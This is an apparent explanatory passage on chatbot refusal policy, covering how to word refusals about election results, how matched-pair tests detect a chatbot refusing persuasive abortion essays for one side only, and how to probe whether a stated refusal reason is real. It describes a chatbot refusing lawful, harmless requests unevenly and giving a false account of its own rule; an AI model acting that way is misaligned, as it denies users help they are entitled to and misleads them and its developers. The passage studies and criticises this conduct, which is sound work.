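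A chatbot that can't check election results has to decline to give them, but it can prevent most of the harm by saying, "I can't look up the results of any election, so my not answering doesn't mean anything is wrong with this one. The state election office publishes certified results." A shop's chatbot could explain that it only deals with orders. Few users would read a political message into that, as long as the chatbot doesn't discuss other elections.

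Better wording can't fix case C. If the chatbot tells a user that it doesn't write persuasive essays about abortion, and then writes one for the other side, the rule is still uneven and the chatbot has also said something false. The developer has to change the rule so that the chatbot writes both essays or neither.

Suppose a test of 100 matched pairs of requests finds 30 in which the chatbot writes only one side's essay. The developer can make the treatment even by having the chatbot answer the 30 requests it refused or refuse the 30 it answered. If the essays are lawful and harmless, the chatbot should normally write them, because refusing both sides would deprive more people of help without benefiting those it had already turned away. Refusing both may be sensible temporarily, while the developer finds the fault, as long as the chatbot says that it is refusing.

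Sometimes the chatbot has a good reason to refuse one essay, for example if the user wants the essay to call for violence against doctors. It should then give that reason and offer to write the essay without the call for violence. The developer can check whether that was the real reason by asking for an essay on the other side that calls for violence against protesters outside clinics. If the chatbot writes that one, it was not.
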